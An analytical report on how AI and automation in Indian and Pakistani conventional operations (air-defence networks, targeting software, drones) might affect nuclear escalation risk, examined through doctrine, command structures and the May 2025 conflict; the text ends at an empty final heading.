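# Military AI and the Risk of Uncontrolled Escalation Between Nuclear-Armed Neighbours

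## The claim, and the nuclear rivalry it concerns

India and Pakistan are neighbours with a disputed border, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They have had six military crises since. Their armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to conventional (non-nuclear) operations in air defence, surveillance, drones and targeting. People still make the decisions about nuclear weapons, but some analysts argue that automation below the nuclear level will make the next crisis harder to predict or control. Khan (2026) makes this argument about the region in *AI is quietly reshaping nuclear risk in South Asia*. She argues that machines will not start a war, but will speed up the exchange of fire, shorten the time for decisions and leave each side less sure that its forces would survive, so a miscalculation could escalate before leaders could stop it.

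Some sceptics expect AI to change little, since both countries keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles, neither government has shown any wish to let software fire them, and leaders have so far stopped every crisis short of full-scale war. Others expect an improvement, because a commander who gets a more accurate picture of the sky sooner has more time to think and less reason to assume the worst.

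### Escalation, and the software that might feed it

A nuclear dyad is a pair of rival states that both have nuclear weapons and plan against each other. India and Pakistan form one, and India and China form another. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, warns against studying the India-Pakistan dyad in isolation. India also arms against China, and China arms against the United States, so *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) describes a chain of loosely linked dyads.

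Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing an important threshold. In a 2025 framework for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer classify escalation by intention.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. India escalated deliberately in 2016, 2019 and 2025, when it responded to terrorist attacks with force of increasing intensity and scope.

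Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act has an effect on the rival that nobody foresaw. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. If Pakistan had read the strikes as an attempt to disarm it and had prepared its nuclear weapons in response, the escalation would have been inadvertent.

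Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Khan imagines a radar misclassifying an object during a cross-border exchange, and a commander retaliating before anyone has verified the report.

A single crisis can involve all of these kinds of escalation. A mistaken shot may provoke a deliberate reply, which may hit something the other side values more than the attacker knew. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better software might prevent the mistaken shot, but it will not dissuade a government that wants to escalate.

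Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first during a crisis. (The SIPRI framework calls much the same thing "strategic stability".) The stand-off of 2001–02 is a fair South Asian example. India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops and Pakistan mobilised against them. Yet on 1 January 2002 the two governments exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear facilities, as a standing agreement requires every year. A government that expected a first strike on those facilities would be unlikely to share their locations, and *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) rightly treats the exchange as a reassuring gesture.

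A decision-support system is software that organises information, predicts events or recommends actions for a human commander. SIPRI divides such systems by function:

- A descriptive system arranges data so that people can take it in. India's automated air-defence networks do this when they combine the reports of separate radars into one picture.
- A predictive system anticipates events. It might estimate whether a Pakistani armoured division that has left its garrison is bound for an exercise or for the border.
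- A prescriptive system recommends a course of action, such as which Indian battery should fire at which drone in an incoming swarm.

The framework's most sceptical claims are about prediction. Software can do well when physics determines the answer, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but badly when it has to infer intentions from movements. The armoured division is one of the harder cases because its speed and heading can be observed but its orders cannot.

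Automated sensing uses software to detect, track and classify objects in radar, satellite, drone or signals data. In South Asia, the use that worries analysts most is searching drone and satellite images for the trucks that carry missiles.

Chernavskikh and Palayer say AI could affect nuclear risk in three places: nuclear command systems, the vehicles that deliver the weapons, and conventional operations. They concentrate on the last, which is also where India and Pakistan are known to be automating. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who compile SIPRI's annual estimates of nuclear arsenals, assume in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that AI in nuclear command does mostly supporting work for now, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. Because of secrecy, they have little evidence to check this against.

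The framework traces two routes from conventional operations to nuclear danger. The first runs through the commander's judgement. A commander who is short of time may accept an opaque system's conclusion without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The second runs through counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. If automated surveillance and precision weapons seem to threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, that state has a reason to act before it loses the means. SIPRI gives no probability for either route and mostly describes what "may" or "could" happen. Whether either route operates in South Asia depends a good deal on how the two countries hold their nuclear weapons.

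### Arsenals, doctrines and who gives the order

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal. Outside analysts estimate it from the missiles, aircraft and bases they can observe, and from how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has probably made. SIPRI's table *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists 190 warheads for India in January 2026, 12 of them deployed and 178 in storage, and 170 for Pakistan, all in storage. A year earlier, the figure for India was 180 warheads, none of them deployed.

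The 12 warheads in the table are notable because analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime and would have to bring the two together before a launch. Kristensen and Korda now see signs of a shift. India has begun to place missiles in sealed canisters and to send one submarine on patrol, and they judge that it may have put a small number of warheads aboard that submarine for occasional voyages. A submarine at sea is hard to find, which makes retaliation more certain and a surprise attack less tempting. But its crew cannot fetch warheads from a depot, so the warheads must already be aboard, which removes one of the slow steps before a launch.

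Both countries can deliver nuclear weapons by aircraft and by land-based missile. Pakistan's missiles range from the Nasr, which can reach 70 kilometres, to the Shaheen III, which has been flight-tested and can reach 2,750 kilometres. India's longer-range missiles are meant for China as much as for Pakistan. Pakistan is behind India at sea. Sood says it has missiles on surface ships, while Kristensen and Korda say its sea-based weapons are still being developed and tested.

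The doctrines differ more than the numbers do. India has had a no-first-use policy since 2003, and says it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. According to Sood, it can make this promise because its conventional forces can deal with most threats it foresees. Pakistan makes no such promise. It considers its conventional forces weaker than India's and relies on what it calls full-spectrum deterrence, threatening to use nuclear weapons at the tactical, operational and strategic levels against conventional as well as nuclear attack. It deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Sood explains that Pakistani planners think this strengthens deterrence, because an Indian general who does not know where the threshold is will stay further from it.

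Pakistan has given some indication of when it might use nuclear weapons. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear programme, listed four conditions that might lead to this for visiting Italian scientists: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its land or air forces, strangles its economy, or pushes it into political collapse or large-scale internal subversion. Yusuf and Zeb read the list as reassurance to Western governments, which then feared early nuclear use, because the conditions are extreme. But two of the four depend on how a conventional war is going, which a leader would learn from the reports of sensors, software and staff officers.

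Yusuf and Zeb call the posture of both countries "recessed deterrence". The United States and the Soviet Union kept weapons on hair-trigger alert, but India and Pakistan would have to take several preparatory steps before either could credibly threaten nuclear use. Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began these steps in any of the crises they studied. This is the sceptics' best argument, and the SIPRI framework partly supports it. States with a launch-on-warning posture can fire on the report of an incoming attack, before it lands. A state that has to assemble its weapons first would take longer, and in that time somebody may discover that the report was false. The framework cites India as such a state. A year after the framework appeared, SIPRI estimated that India had deployed some of its 190 warheads, which weakens the argument, but 178 remain in storage.

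In India, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can order the use of nuclear weapons, under arrangements the government announced in January 2003. Pakistan's equivalent is the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs under a 2010 law. The Strategic Plans Division manages Pakistan's stockpile.

Civilians formally preside in both countries, but Pakistan's laws have been changing in the army's favour. The country's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in late 2025, made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, with primacy over the heads of the air force and navy. He also gained full command over the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). In July 2026 the prime minister promoted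 General Aamer Raza to four-star rank and appointed him Commander National Strategic Command, as reported in The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). On 20 August the National Assembly passed a bill to bring the nuclear law into line with the amendment, according to the state news agency APP's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026). The bill substitutes the chief of defence forces for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and makes him a member of the National Command Authority, according to the news site Nukta.

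How much this changes in practice is debatable. An opinion article in Asia Times stresses continuity, saying that since 1998 army officers have run the Strategic Plans Division and chaired the Joint Chiefs, while air force and navy officers have commanded their own services' nuclear units. Still, one man now leads the conventional war and commands the division that looks after the warheads. The SIPRI framework recommends several layers of human authorisation to guard against technical failure and automation bias. If those layers all rely on one commander's picture of the battle, they offer less protection than independent layers would.

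### Six crises and a paradox

Indian and Pakistani writers agree on the count since 1998:

- **1999, Kargil.** Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights above India's road to Ladakh. India had cleared them by 26 July, using aircraft under orders not to cross the line.
- **2001–02.** Gunmen attacked India's parliament, and the two armies faced each other for some ten months without going to war.
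- **2008, Mumbai.** An attack by ten men from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba left 174 people dead. India chose not to strike.
- **2016, Uri.** After an attack on an army camp, India sent soldiers across the Line of Control.
- **2019, Pulwama and Balakot.** Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, and Pakistan replied from the air.
- **2025, Pahalgam.** An attack on tourists in Kashmir led to the fighting of 7–10 May, which India calls Operation Sindoor and Pakistan calls Marka-e-Haq.

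The list looks odd for two countries that can destroy each other's cities. Theorists call the pattern the stability–instability paradox. If both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, each knows that an all-out war could end in its own destruction, so each expects the other to avoid one. This expectation makes the relationship more stable at the level of all-out war, but it also makes a limited attack safer to try, because the victim will hesitate to answer it in full.

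The Kargil war, the standard example, came a few months after the two prime ministers signed a declaration in Lahore meant to steady relations. In Sood's reading, Pakistan's army believed its nuclear weapons protected it, so it could seize territory and rely on outside powers to restrain India. India has since applied the same logic, assuming it can carry out limited strikes without crossing Pakistan's nuclear threshold, though each strike risks misjudging where that threshold lies.

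The paradox explains why conventional automation matters to nuclear risk. Air-defence networks, drones and targeting software are used in low-level conflict, which occurs regularly in South Asia. Khan expects the paradox to intensify as battlefields become more transparent and reaction times shrink.

The sceptics see restraint in the same six crises. Sood concludes that leaders on both sides have contained escalation "rather adeptly" once the initial violence was over. Yusuf and Zeb find that most of what outsiders call nuclear signalling was noise, aimed largely at Washington. Their agreement carries some weight because Moeed Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan and Sood spent his career on the Indian side. Each is still kinder to his own country. Sood calls Pakistan's Kargil operation "brazen", while Yusuf and Zeb, whose case studies start in 2001, find India's signals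 in that year's crisis "highly provocative".

Six crises are also a small sample. Even if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would have been about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Most of them took place before either side had much automation.

### The argument in six premises

Laid out in steps, the case for worry looks like this:

1. Both states rely on automation in conventional operations.
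2. Automated systems, alone or reacting to each other, behave in ways nobody foresees.
3. They leave people less time to correct errors.
4. People defer to machine output, and machine advice leans towards escalation.
5. Automated sensing makes nuclear forces look findable, which rewards acting early.
6. Short distances, small arsenals and poor communication make all this more dangerous between neighbours.

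Everything depends on premise 1. If automation is marginal to the way the two forces fight, the others describe somebody else's war.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together describe how an error arises and why it goes uncorrected. The error may come from behaviour that nobody foresaw or from advice that was too aggressive. It can go uncorrected either because people have no time to catch it or because they are not inclined to look. A commander who never questions the screen will pass on a false report even with an hour to spare, and a sceptical one may have no means of checking it in forty seconds. So showing that automation gives commanders more time would refute premise 3 but would not answer the worry about deference in premise 4.

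Premise 5 does not depend on error. A surveillance network that correctly located every Pakistani launcher would frighten Pakistan more than an error-prone one. Making these systems reliable would therefore address much of the concern in premises 2 to 4 but might make the problem in premise 5 worse. The launchers need not actually be findable, because leaders act on how vulnerable they believe they are. SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller and less varied arsenals, such as India's and Pakistan's, may become more exposed.

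Premise 6 strengthens the case but is not essential to it. The other five could hold between the United States and Russia, which are far apart but have thousands of warheads and keep many of them on alert. Only the claim that neighbours run the greater risk depends on premise 6, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Lahore is about 30 miles from the Indian city of Amritsar, so a government would have little time to respond to a missile. In 2001–02 the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies' operations chiefs went unused, and the governments communicated through public statements and foreign intermediaries. But proximity can also discourage a nuclear attack, because the fallout may drift back over the country that launched it.

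The conclusion itself comes in three versions, and writers on both sides of the argument slide between them.

The mildest claim is that crises will become harder to predict, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to support it. This is not necessarily harmful, since leaders who cannot foresee what a clash will lead to may decide against starting one. Pakistan's doctrine relies on this effect.

A stronger version is that crises will become harder to control. It requires premise 1, some source of error, and a reason why people fail to correct the error. A crisis can be hard to predict and still be controlled. Mahmud Durrani, Pakistan's national security adviser at the time of the Mumbai attacks, recalled that the leadership afterwards put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 per cent, yet both governments kept the crisis under control. Conversely, two gun batteries that automatically return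 fire are perfectly predictable, but nobody may be able to stop them in time once they have started.

The gravest version of the claim is that a crisis will become more likely to end in nuclear use. Loss of control over a conventional fight does not establish this by itself, because something must still cause the fight to turn nuclear. Premise 5 gives one possible cause, the fear of losing nuclear weapons before they can be used. Another is a conventional war that continues until it meets one of Kidwai's conditions. In either case, people would still have to take the preparatory steps that Yusuf and Zeb describe, while somebody could still change their minds. Evidence that a drone swarm or a targeting program behaves erratically may therefore strongly support the mildest conclusion but give very little support to this one.

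## What India and Pakistan have automated, and the May 2025 conflict

Premise 1 is that both states rely on automation in conventional operations. India has published enough to support this for air defence and for finding targets on the ground. Pakistan has published much less, so the evidence that it relies on automation comes from an institution, an exercise and its air force's performance in May 2025. Reliance is hard to establish because an army can own a lot of software and still fight much as it did before. It therefore helps to know each system's inputs and outputs, and at what point a person decides.

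### India's air-defence networks

The Indian Air Force's Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS) combines data from ground radars, airborne sensors, civilian radars and the air force's command centres into a single live picture of the airspace. Unacademy's *IAF’s Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS)*, a study guide for Indian examination candidates, gives the system's working principle as centralised control and decentralised execution. Controllers at a headquarters see the combined picture and direct the defence, and the units nearest the threat do the shooting.

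Akashteer, the army's counterpart to IACCS, monitors low-level airspace over a battle area and controls the army's air-defence guns and missiles. State-run Bharat Electronics developed both systems and won a 1,982 crore rupee (about $240 million) contract for Akashteer in March 2023. The army began using it around a year before the May 2025 conflict, according to The Week's *Akashteer, India's automated air defence control and reporting system, redefines modern warfare* (2025). It connects to IACCS and to Trigun, the navy's system for tracking activity at sea.

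The connection between Akashteer and IACCS was new when the fighting began. In January of that year, Katoch (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once ran the army's information systems, wrote in *The Akashteer-IACCS Combo* that the army and air force were still integrating the two systems.

A gunner and an air-force controller with separate radar pictures may disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly. In the 2019 crisis, India's air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters. Sharing one radar picture makes that kind of mistake less likely, but any error in it reaches everybody at once.

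What a person decides is harder to establish. "Controls" could mean that the software displays a threat and an officer picks a battery to fire at it, or that the software picks the battery and the officer can only object. PIB, the Indian government's press office, wrote of Akashteer: "It listened. It calculated. It struck." Taken literally, that describes a weapon that fires by itself, but the passage is close to advertising. PIB also credited the system with neutralising every projectile that Pakistan sent on the night of 9–10 May, although Indian officials had acknowledged the next morning that drones caused limited damage at four sites.

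### The army's targeting software and the 94 per cent

On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni briefed reporters in New Delhi about AI in the May conflict. During the fighting he had headed the army's information-systems directorate, which developed some of the software he described. Much of what outsiders know about the army's use of AI comes from this one briefing.

The most important program he described is an electronic-intelligence application. Indian agencies had recorded Pakistani radio emissions for about 26 years, along with the frequencies, movements and units of particular equipment. Developers trained a model on these records. During the conflict, the application combined the model with live data from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors to estimate where a given gun or missile unit was. The results appeared on a single screen for the commander to act on,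 according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. A person therefore decided whether to fire at a location, but could hardly have repeated the analysis used to identify it.

The Tribune adds that developers modified this application "in record time" during the operation. The phrase was meant as praise, but it also means that the army changed a targeting tool during a four-day conflict, when nobody can have had long to test the new version.

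A second system, Trinetra, works with Project Sanjay, the army's network that gathers feeds from ground and aerial sensors. Together they give commanders a common picture of the battlefield, which makes them descriptive systems in SIPRI's terms. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* lists them alongside the electronic-intelligence application and a weather program that forecast wind deep inside Pakistani territory to help gunners aim long-range artillery.

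Small language models, which are cheaper and more limited than the models behind chatbots, helped to collate and analyse intelligence. AI also helped staff to assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting. At the joint control centre, software produced heat maps to help commanders decide where to send resources, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). Of these tools, the heat maps come closest to giving advice, because they highlight which sectors matter most, though officers remain free to choose others.

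Sahni said that about 23 applications together supplied an operational, intelligence and logistics picture, as well as assessments of damage after strikes. Some of these may be ordinary logistics software, and the total does not measure how many decisions depended on AI. He also reported a 1,200 per cent increase in users. Without a starting figure, that could be a rise from 100 users to 1,300 or from 10,000 to 130,000.

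The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the three outlets attached it to different tasks. ThePrint quoted Sahni as claiming 94 per cent for pinpointing where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. The Tribune reported "more than 94 per cent" for locating targets and enabling strikes on them. Rediff reported over 90 per cent for tracking the adversary's sensors, their signatures and the units that held them. An army can know which unit holds a radar without knowing where to aim a shell. None of the three outlets reported how close an estimate had to be to count as correct, how many estimates the army checked, or how it checked them.

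Even a carefully measured 94 per cent could mean two things. It could be the share of reported locations that held a Pakistani unit, in which case 6 in every 100 reports were wrong. Or it could be the share of real units that the software found, which does not count false alarms. Suppose 100 real units were hidden among 2,000 possible sites. If the software found 94 of them but also flagged 6 per cent of the 1,900 empty sites, it would produce 114 false reports, and only 45 per cent of its reports would be right. These numbers are invented, but nothing the army has published rules them out.

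Counting hits also gives every missile unit the same weight. Correctly locating a battery that can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles would count as just one more success, even though attacking it might alarm Pakistan's leaders more than a dozen misses would.

### Additions since the conflict, and the nuclear chain of command

Sahni expected a large language model built for the military to be fully functional, after testing and validation, in about six months, or around April 2026. He presented it as an upgrade to the existing tools, which the army had trained on its own data. The press accounts do not make clear what commanders would use it for.

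On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). A separate Sarvam division called Chanakya will build software for operations, training and decision support, using general-purpose models such as the company's Sarvam 105B. The defence ministry's priorities include target acquisition and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop", from detecting a target to firing on it, with people overseeing operational decisions, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026).

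This would put AI closer to the decision to fire than a weather forecast or a heat map does. It would also give all three services the same underlying models, so lessons from one service's projects could help the others, but a flaw in a shared model would spread across them too. For now the agreement is a memorandum of understanding announced by the supplier, which is better evidence of intent than of capability.

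As far as outsiders can tell, none of this software reaches the nuclear chain of command. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI there does mainly supporting work, which they contrast with the riskier uses of authorising a launch, choosing targets or advising leaders in a crisis. They cite Lora Saalman's February 2026 SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which found that India has released only limited official information on how it commands its nuclear forces. The survey does not cover Pakistan, so the judgement is reasonable for India but little more than a guess for Pakistan.

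Even if AI were kept out of nuclear command, its output would still reach the people in charge. In a crisis, an Indian prime minister would presumably rely on the same air picture and battlefield reports as everyone else, and software now helps assemble both.

### What Pakistan has shown

The Pakistan Air Force set up a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020 to develop machine learning for military use. In February 2026 it held an exercise called Golden Eagle, which it presented as practice in AI-enabled, networked air operations. Neither the centre nor the exercise is enough to establish which tasks the air force has automated. An air force can describe an exercise as AI-enabled when software plans the sorties, sorts radar tracks, or recommends which pilot should fire, and those uses carry very different risks.

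The better evidence comes from combat. On the first night of the May conflict, Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, and its officers credited their work on the "electromagnetic operational environment", meaning the radar and radio signals both sides depended on. Some outside observers suspect that Pakistan had connected its ground and airborne sensors more closely to its fighters. If so, its pilots were relying on automatic data-sharing, whether or not that counts as AI. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for India and probably true of Pakistan in the air.

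### Four days in May

The fullest early reconstruction of the conflict is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. He published it 18 days after the ceasefire and expected that he or others would have to rewrite it several times. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the London think tank British American Security Information Council (BASIC), draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel.

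The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied any part in the attack, called it a false-flag operation and offered a joint investigation, which India refused. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a river-sharing agreement that had survived every crisis since 1960. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

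Shortly after one in the morning on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Seven were in or near Kashmir, where the Indian Army appears to have used guided artillery and drones. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, lie deeper in Pakistani Punjab than India had struck since the 1971 war. India reportedly hit these two with SCALP cruise missiles and glide bombs, and debris suggests that it also fired the BrahMos, a cruise missile it developed with Russia. India avoided military targets and called the operation "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature". It claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan reported that 40 civilians were killed, including 15 children. Clary doubts that many militants were at the sites, since Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been emptying likely targets.

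Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night. Clary found evidence for up to four losses, including wreckage of Rafale and Mirage 2000 jets, which Pakistan does not fly. Indian officials at first neither confirmed nor denied any losses. On 31 May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged that India had lost aircraft but rejected the figure of six. India's restraint may have contributed to the losses, because it spared military targets and so left Pakistan's air defences intact.

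India says Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan denied this, and kept denying any such attacks until the last night of the conflict. Clary thinks drone attacks probably took place. Videos and witnesses confirm that Indian air defences were firing, although he found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the first two mornings.

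India answered on the morning of 8 May by sending drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, and claimed to have disabled one in Lahore. It described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan acknowledged four wounded soldiers and some damaged equipment. But Pakistan's army had told the public that it had not attacked India, so Pakistanis saw the drones as new aggression, and the military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some of the drones were sent against Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities.

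India reportedly used two Israeli designs that morning, the Harpy and the newer Harop. The Harpy is the clearest case in the conflict of a machine selecting its own target. After launch it circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives at the source without an operator's approval. People decide when and where to send it, but not which radar it hits. The design long predates the current wave of AI, so this kind of autonomy does not require sophisticated software.

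Clary suggests that Pakistani crews may have reduced their radar emissions to protect themselves. That would have made the anti-radar drones less effective. It would also have given India's electronic-intelligence application fewer new signals, so accuracy measured on the first day might not have lasted until the third.

Pakistan launched a similar and perhaps larger wave the following night. India counted several hundred drone attacks by 9 May and described them as an effort to test its air defences and gather intelligence. According to the Indian press, most of the drones were crude, but they cluttered the radars and helped conceal better ones. India sent armed drones against four more air-defence sites and claimed to have destroyed another radar, while Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 drones.

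India had bought Akashteer for this sort of attack, with more objects in the sky than gunners on separate screens could easily sort. Satellite images support the claim that little got through, but it is much harder to tell how far the software was responsible. India had also bought a range of anti-drone weapons and rewritten its procedures after studying the wars in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, and many of the incoming drones were of poor quality.

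Meanwhile soldiers on the Line of Control fought with small arms, mortars and artillery, mostly from fixed positions. This may well have been the least automated part of the conflict, and it plausibly accounted for most of the deaths. More than 50 people died there, out of fewer than 200 in the whole conflict.

On 9 May Vice President JD Vance, who a day earlier had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN attributed Vance's reversal to "alarming intelligence", which by its chronology arrived before the heaviest strikes. Clary considers two possible explanations, that Pakistan was preparing to fire ballistic missiles or that American analysts had noticed a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. A change in readiness would weaken the sceptics' claim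 that Pakistan has never begun the steps towards nuclear use, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened. McClafferty cites a later Wall Street Journal report that the intelligence concerned an Indian BrahMos launch.

The accounts conflict most over the night of 9–10 May. Shortly after midnight, Indian defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. At around 1:45 am Pakistani time, Pakistan's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in Indian Punjab. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread signs that an Indian attack was coming. McClafferty dates the first Indian strikes to 1:10 am Pakistani time, which would mean they were already under way when the spokesman spoke.

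India hit at least eleven sites that night, including air bases, radar stations and a drone centre. It used cruise missiles and other long-range weapons, with decoy drones to confuse the defences. One target was Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and some observers took the strike there as a nuclear threat. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said it had been time to "convey some message" after "relentless attacks" by drones. Satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, but not enough to disable them.

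In its own attack, Operation Bunyanum Marsoos, Pakistan used larger attack drones and, for the first time against India, conventionally armed ballistic missiles. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 air bases and the destruction of part of an S-400, India's Russian-made air-defence system. India conceded limited damage at four locations. No satellite image or photograph clearly supports Pakistan's claims, and Clary thinks most or all of the ballistic missiles missed or were shot down.

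At 7:30 am Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing the military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Three hours after the report, Pakistan's defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. The announcement may have prompted Rubio's call, or the call may have persuaded Pakistan to drop the meeting. Clary considers the announcement potentially the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict, but judges that there was less nuclear signalling overall than in many earlier crises.

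Washington published its summary of the call at about 8:30 am Indian time. Indian officials say that Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart at 9:15, but the Indian officer was in meetings and did not pick up. The two spoke at 1:15 pm and agreed a ceasefire at 3:30 pm. President Donald Trump announced it at 5:25 pm, before either government did, and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked Washington, but India insists that the two armies settled the matter themselves, at Pakistan's request.

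### Restraint, or rescue

Clary thinks both sides calibrated their actions. India struck militant sites first, then radars, then air bases. There is no evidence that either side sent a crewed aircraft across the border, the two navies manoeuvred without fighting, and neither army tried to take ground. By 10 May the sequence of strikes was so confused that either government could have claimed that the next move was its own, but neither did. In Clary's account, the two sides sometimes missed the level of escalation they intended, but never ended up several levels above it.

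The same four days can also look like a series of surprises that outsiders brought to an end, and Clary himself provides much of the evidence for this. Each government was at times unprepared for the other's choices and probably saw some of the replies as escalation. The Americans carried messages when direct contact was failing, and Clary thinks no other mediator was as effective.

McClafferty, drawing on her interviews, takes a position between these readings. She applies a scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, who classify nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. She places May 2025 among the crises with weak incentives and good control, which is the stability–instability paradox at a higher level of violence than before. She thinks the escalation was mainly deliberate, but that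 crises between the two countries may be moving towards brinkmanship, in which the incentives stay weak but leaders have less control over escalation.

McClafferty's material supports the first conclusion better than the second. Her interviewees could report how each country's experts understood the crisis, and they disagreed. Indian officials believe they have shown that India can carry out conventional strikes without crossing Pakistan's nuclear threshold, while Pakistani officials believe they have closed off that option. If both governments act on these lessons, India will strike harder next time and Pakistan will answer sooner. One interviewee expected the next confrontation to start "from where [India and Pakistan] left it on May 10th." McClafferty also blames "advanced technologies" and shorter decision times for weakening control, but she gives no measurement of how long decisions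 took and no case in which a machine forced one.

According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI credits both sides with avoiding further escalation, but its 2026 yearbook also concludes that rapid, unexpected escalation to the nuclear level remains a serious concern after the clash.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the fighting would have stopped on 10 May without Rubio. India had offered since 7 May to stop if Pakistan did, and repeated the offer that morning, so the terms were available without him. But Pakistan's officers apparently called their counterparts only after he had spoken to Munir, and India waited hours before taking the call. Most likely, both governments wanted to stop and American pressure made them do so sooner. That is somewhat reassuring, but a few more hours of fighting could have brought another round of missiles.

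Better information may not always calm a crisis. When Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire, it probably had little idea of what its own strikes had achieved, because damage assessments take longer than a morning. Clary thinks its leaders may have felt they had hit back and made their point. With a fast, accurate automated assessment, they might have learned that most of their missiles had failed, and it is not obvious that this would have made it easier for them to stop.

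### Drones as a cheaper step

Drones might slow escalation if they give governments an option between a protest and an air raid. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested part of this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He compared how groups of national security professionals responded to crisis scenarios in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that some groups lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with a crew.

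Groups that had lost a drone retaliated with more restraint. With nobody dead or captured, they had less cause for anger and less need to prove their resolve. Lin-Greenberg calls this logic "remote-controlled restraint". It is compatible with the older worry that drones make leaders readier to start a fight, since drones could lead to more clashes while keeping each one smaller.

South Asian experience fits the part of the argument about restraint fairly well. In 2019 Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and his fate became a crisis of its own. In 2025 both sides lost many drones, but no crew were killed or captured in those losses. India described its reply as "in the same domain", which suggests that its planners regarded drone strikes as a distinct and limited step.

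But Lin-Greenberg tested how people react to losing a drone, and the more pressing question in May 2025 was how they react to drone attacks. After the first air strikes, Indian leaders tolerated two nights of drone attacks and then, by Bharti's account, fired cruise missiles at the air bases in response.

The drone strikes also made further escalation easier in practice. Every radar that an Indian drone destroyed on 8 or 9 May made a larger air attack on 10 May less dangerous for India, which gave India less reason to stop. Deniability did further harm, because Pakistan could disown a drone raid much more easily than a raid by its own pilots, and this made India's reply look unprovoked.

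Judging from this one conflict, drones probably delayed the heaviest strikes by a day or two, then made them easier to carry out. The delay was useful because it gave Washington time to change its mind. But drones did not prevent escalation, because neither government treated a drone exchange as a sufficient response.

### How much the software mattered

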